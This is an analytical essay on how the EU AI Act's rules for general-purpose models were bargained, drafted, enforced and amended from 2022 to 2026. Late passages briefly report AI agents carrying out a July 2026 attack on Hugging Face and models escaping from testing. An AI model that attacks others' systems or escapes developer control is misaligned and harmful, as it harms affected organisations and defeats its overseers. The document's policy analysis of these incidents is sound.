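France started the Council's work on general-purpose systems. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that governments discussed a French text in May 2022 that covered these systems, including open-source ones. The final version, in the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), accepted that general-purpose systems needed rules but postponed deciding what the rules would be. It would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to these systems, but only after the Commission had consulted, studied the requirements' impact and specified how they should apply.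 The Commission would do this through an implementing act, a type of detailed rule that national governments supervise.

This fairly cautious text still drew objections. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry's trade association, argued that legislators shouldn't leave such a central question to the EU's administration. BusinessEurope, which represents employers' federations, complained that broad rules for general-purpose systems contradicted the Act's focus on risky uses. Companies may object to a vague duty because they can't tell what it will cost them.

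OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers approved the Council's position. Parliament had another six months to respond to ChatGPT before adopting its mandate on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

Parliament's text regulated "foundation models", which Inside Privacy describes as models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to test the model extensively, for example with independent experts, check its training data for bias, reduce energy use, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.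 Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) lists further duties for models that generate text, images, audio or video, including safeguards against unlawful content and a public summary of copyrighted training data.

Parliament's version was the only draft with detailed rules for foundation models, according to *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024), which went to press before the final text was ready. The law firm Fieldfisher called the duties in the May version "extremely far-reaching" and thought developers would probably have had to withdraw models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 immediately if the rules had been in force.

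Even so, Microsoft, one of the largest companies, preferred to build on Parliament's text. Its paper to negotiators recommended deleting the Council's articles on general-purpose systems and keeping Parliament's concept of foundation models, with a tighter definition and more "feasible" duties (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft may have preferred a short list of duties written for models to high-risk rules that the Commission would adapt later. Parliament's text was stronger on most points, but it was also clearer about what companies would have to do.

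### The three-country paper

By the autumn of 2023, negotiators were making progress on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for more powerful models. Then Germany, France and Italy changed their position. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), they did so under pressure from domestic AI companies, and the reversal put the whole Act at risk.

The three governments circulated an informal paper in November. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that they opposed statutory rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for an interim period. There would be no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, short technical descriptions of a model. In the paper, as quoted by TechInformed, the governments argued that the risks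 come from how people apply AI systems and not from "the technology itself".

That argument is reasonable for a hiring tool, where most of the danger depends on how an employer uses it. It is weaker for a model that can help someone design a biological weapon, because the developer is much better able to test for that ability than the thousands of companies that build products on the model.

France's reversal is the most striking, since its own presidency had drafted the Council's first rules for general-purpose systems. Three researchers founded Mistral, the country's best-known developer, after that, in April 2023, and Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser. Germany had a developer of its own, Aleph Alpha. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes how President Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers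 such as Mistral. It also cites public and covert lobbying by large American technology companies and a campaign by LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI.

Supporters of the exemptions argued that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American companies. In February 2024, about eleven weeks after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Several members of Parliament complained that Mistral had presented itself as Europe's independent alternative while negotiating with Microsoft. The partnership makes Mistral look like a less reliable advocate of European independence, though it doesn't disprove the argument about competition.

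Parliament's strong mandate may have provoked the three-country paper, since Mistral would have had little reason to lobby against a text without duties for models. However, the governments objected in November, when negotiators were already discussing a milder text. Mistral had also grown quickly since June, and it raised hundreds of millions of euros that December. Even modest duties might have met the same resistance, because the governments now had a national champion to protect.

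### What the December agreement kept

The Commission answered the three governments with a weaker tiered text, and Spain's compromise of 28 November took the same approach. The presidency described its compromise as containing "only very limited obligations". The heavier duties would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations or available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Companies could follow codes of practice to show that they met their legal duties, whereas the three governments had proposed codes instead of such duties.

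The provisional agreement that Parliament and the Council reached on 9 December set the computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Spain's text. At the recent pace of growth in training compute, the lower threshold brought frontier models under the heavier duties about 20 months earlier than Spain's figure would have. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), GPT-4 and similar models already qualified.

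The law calls models in the upper tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that it doesn't belong in that tier, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The number of business users became one of several factors the Commission considers.

The table compares the enacted rules with Parliament's mandate and Spain's compromise. It omits the Council's 2022 position because that position left most of the rules' content to a later implementing act.

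| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Spain's compromise, 28 November 2023 | Enacted law | Whose position the result resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules | Duties in the law itself | Duties in the law, with codes to show compliance | Same as Spain's compromise | Parliament's, with codes as a concession to the three governments |
| Who has the heaviest duties | All developers of foundation models | Over 10^26 operations or 10,000 business users | Over 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission | Between the two sides |
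| Risk assessment and reduction | All models | Upper tier | Upper tier | Parliament's, for fewer models |
| Model evaluation | All models, for example with independent experts | All models | Upper tier, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour | Parliament's, for fewer models |
| Cybersecurity | All models | Upper tier | Upper tier | Parliament's, for fewer models |
| Technical documentation | All models | All models | All models, except open ones below the upper tier | Parliament's, with an exemption for open models |
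| Training data | Summary of copyrighted material, for generative models | Summary of all training content, and a copyright policy | Same as Spain's compromise | Parliament's, slightly stronger |
| Energy use | Reduce it | Possible subject for the codes | Document it | Between the two sides |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty for these models | Upper tier reports without undue delay | Same as Spain's compromise | Neither side's; stronger than both |
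| Enforcement | National authorities, with an AI Office to coordinate | AI Office inside the Commission | Same as Spain's compromise | Neither side's |

Parliament won on the main question, whether developers would have binding duties at all, and most of the enacted duties resemble ones in its mandate. It gave up most of its demand that these duties apply to every model. It also won part of the dispute over how the rules could be changed later. The Commission can revise the computing threshold through delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block, whereas Spain had wanted implementing acts.

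The three governments did much worse, as research on extreme positions in the Council would predict, but they got part of what they wanted. Mistral's published models were far below 10^25 operations in December 2023, so the upper tier was no immediate concern. Open models below that tier were also exempt from most of the documentation duties. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), their developers still have to comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of training data. The tiers protected Mistral much as revenue thresholds protect start-ups in American bills, although Mistral hoped to train larger models later.

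Parliament may also have accepted some police use of live facial recognition in exchange for these rules. Its amendments, which are reproduced on EUR-Lex, removed every exception that would have let police use the technology in public places. The final law restored several exceptions, with conditions. The presidency's note listed twelve subjects for the last round of talks, so negotiators had plenty of opportunities to trade one for another, but there is no public proof that they traded these two.

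Academic work on the Act contains little about who won the bargaining. *Taxonomy to Regulation* compares the Commission's proposal with the final draft and deliberately leaves out the steps in between. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* identifies lobbyists but doesn't measure their influence. Based on the documents alone, the case fits the prediction that a strong opening position preserves more demands after amendment. But ChatGPT had changed the politics of AI, and governments wanted the rest of the Act, so Parliament might have won similar rules with a milder mandate.

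### The Code of Practice

The law requires developers in the upper tier to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't specify in detail how. Negotiators left that to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote between late 2024 and July 2025 with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. A developer can follow the code to show that it complies with the law, or it can refuse to sign and convince the Commission another way.

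Parliament had already won the duties, but drafting the code gave companies another chance to bargain over what those duties meant in practice. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025.

Outside evaluation was one of the most disputed subjects. The Act doesn't expressly require it. Parliament's mandate had mentioned involving independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, and the preamble of the enacted law allows testing to be internal or external. The first draft of the code went further and called for sufficient independent testing before an upper-tier model's release, but didn't define how much was sufficient.

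The final code still requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can skip them if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. The first exception avoids repeating expensive tests on a minor update. The second is easier to abuse, because the developer judges who is qualified. Still, the requirement stayed in the code through eight months of drafting, while legislators in California and New York removed audits from their bills.

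The drafters weakened other parts of the code more. Early drafts required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies would merely consider, a change that civil society groups opposed. The final code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies need only publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

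The incident deadlines became quite strict. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Theft of model weights counts as a breach even if nobody has been hurt, so the code is stricter on this point than the three American state laws.

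Companies and the US government pressed for changes throughout. Meta called an early version of the code unworkable, and the US mission to the EU objected to it in a letter to the Commission in April 2025. In early July, a week before the final version appeared, the heads of Mistral, Airbus, ASML and other European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models, and Mistral then signed the code.

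*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rules on copyright. Its choice suggests that the safety duties weren't the hardest part for every developer to accept, even though they apply to the most dangerous risks.

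### Liability

The AI Act requires companies to take precautions but doesn't say when they must compensate people they harm. The Commission addressed compensation in two separate proposals, which it published on the same day in September 2022.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped people sue when someone's fault led an AI system to cause harm. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases it could also have presumed that the company's breach of a duty caused the harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. This was more modest than Parliament's 2020 request for strict liability, under which operators of high-risk AI would have had to pay for harm even if they had been careful.

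The proposed directive failed despite its modest opening position. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it did so that October. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament responsible for the file, had wanted to keep working on it. Industry groups had argued that the directive would duplicate other laws, and the Commission was by then trying to simplify its digital rules.

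The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024. It updates a law from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, now counts as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if it seems likely.

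The stricter type of liability therefore passed while the milder one failed, partly because strict liability for defective products already existed and the revision extended it to software. The AI Liability Directive would have interfered with national rules on fault, which differ widely.

The revised directive leaves large gaps, though. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, or damage to property and data that they don't use exclusively for work. As a company, Hugging Face couldn't use the directive to recover the costs of an attack like the one OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026. A person who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring system couldn't use it either. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

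Putting liability in separate proposals protected the AI Act. Unlike the opponents of SB 1047, companies that opposed the liability rules had no need to fight the whole Act. But the separation also let the Commission abandon the AI Liability Directive without losing anything else, so the directive's supporters had little to bargain with.

### Enforcement from August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models that were on the market before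 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

Of the eight provisions on the checklist, the EU's rules include a regulator, enforcement before harm, incident reporting and large penalties. EU whistleblower law protects people who report violations, and the AI Office has opened a channel for such reports. Independent evaluation appears only in the code. The Act has no shutdown duty or general ban on unsafe release, although the power to restrict a model can have a similar effect in individual cases.

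The AI Office first used its powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't taken part in informal talks about compliance and still hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data, a year after these became compulsory.

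Mätzler, who represents developers in their dealings with the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had previously been very cooperative. He interprets the requests as a sign that it now expects developers to have their documents ready. However, the office has limited capacity to check those documents. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

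The Hugging Face attack happened less than three weeks before the powers began. It exposed a possible gap in the law, because the Act may not cover models that escape from testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some legal experts think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

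The gap goes back to the 2023 bargaining. Spain's compromise definition of a general-purpose model excluded models used for research, development and prototyping before release, and the enacted law has a similar exclusion. This probably seemed harmless when most people expected the danger to come from released products. The official's interpretation would let the Commission act after a model escaped, but by then it would be too late to make the developer assess that risk beforehand. The code partly fills the gap, because its signatories promise to assess risks during development as well. California and New York, whose laws came later, require large developers to report on risks from models they use internally.

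On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said it also believed developers didn't always know what their own agents were doing. The Commission always starts with requests for information, she added, and could open investigations later.

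Virkkunen also told reporters that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. Her claim goes further than the Act, which requires evaluation but leaves external testing to the code. If the Commission expects every developer to meet the code's standard, the external testing that the drafters kept in 2025 could become compulsory in practice, even for Meta.

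Campaigners want the Commission to go further. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), signatories asked EU leaders to support the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Otherwise, a developer could avoid those duties by understating its training compute.

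### The 2026 omnibus and what has lasted

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act in a package of amendments called the omnibus. It argued that companies couldn't prepare for the high-risk rules because the technical standards weren't ready. Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They moved the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The omnibus also added bans, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material.

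The European executives who asked for a two-year pause in July 2025 got most of what they wanted for high-risk uses, with delays of 16 months and one year. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Those duties had nearly prevented an agreement in 2023, but they have so far lasted better than the high-risk rules, the core of the Commission's original proposal.

The difference probably depends more on who has to comply than on how strong Parliament's opening position was. High-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks, hospitals and employers, and any government can find domestic companies that want relief. The upper tier for general-purpose models affects few developers, most of them American, and the largest had already accepted the code. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 would also have made it embarrassing to postpone rules on loss of control and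 cybersecurity.

What Parliament won in the text has therefore mostly survived, but its practical value depends on a regulator that by late November had only asked questions. Enforcement also carries a political risk that was less obvious in 2023. According to Soares, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission fears retaliation, it might leave the AI Act intact but enforce it gently, which would help developers without a vote to weaken the text.
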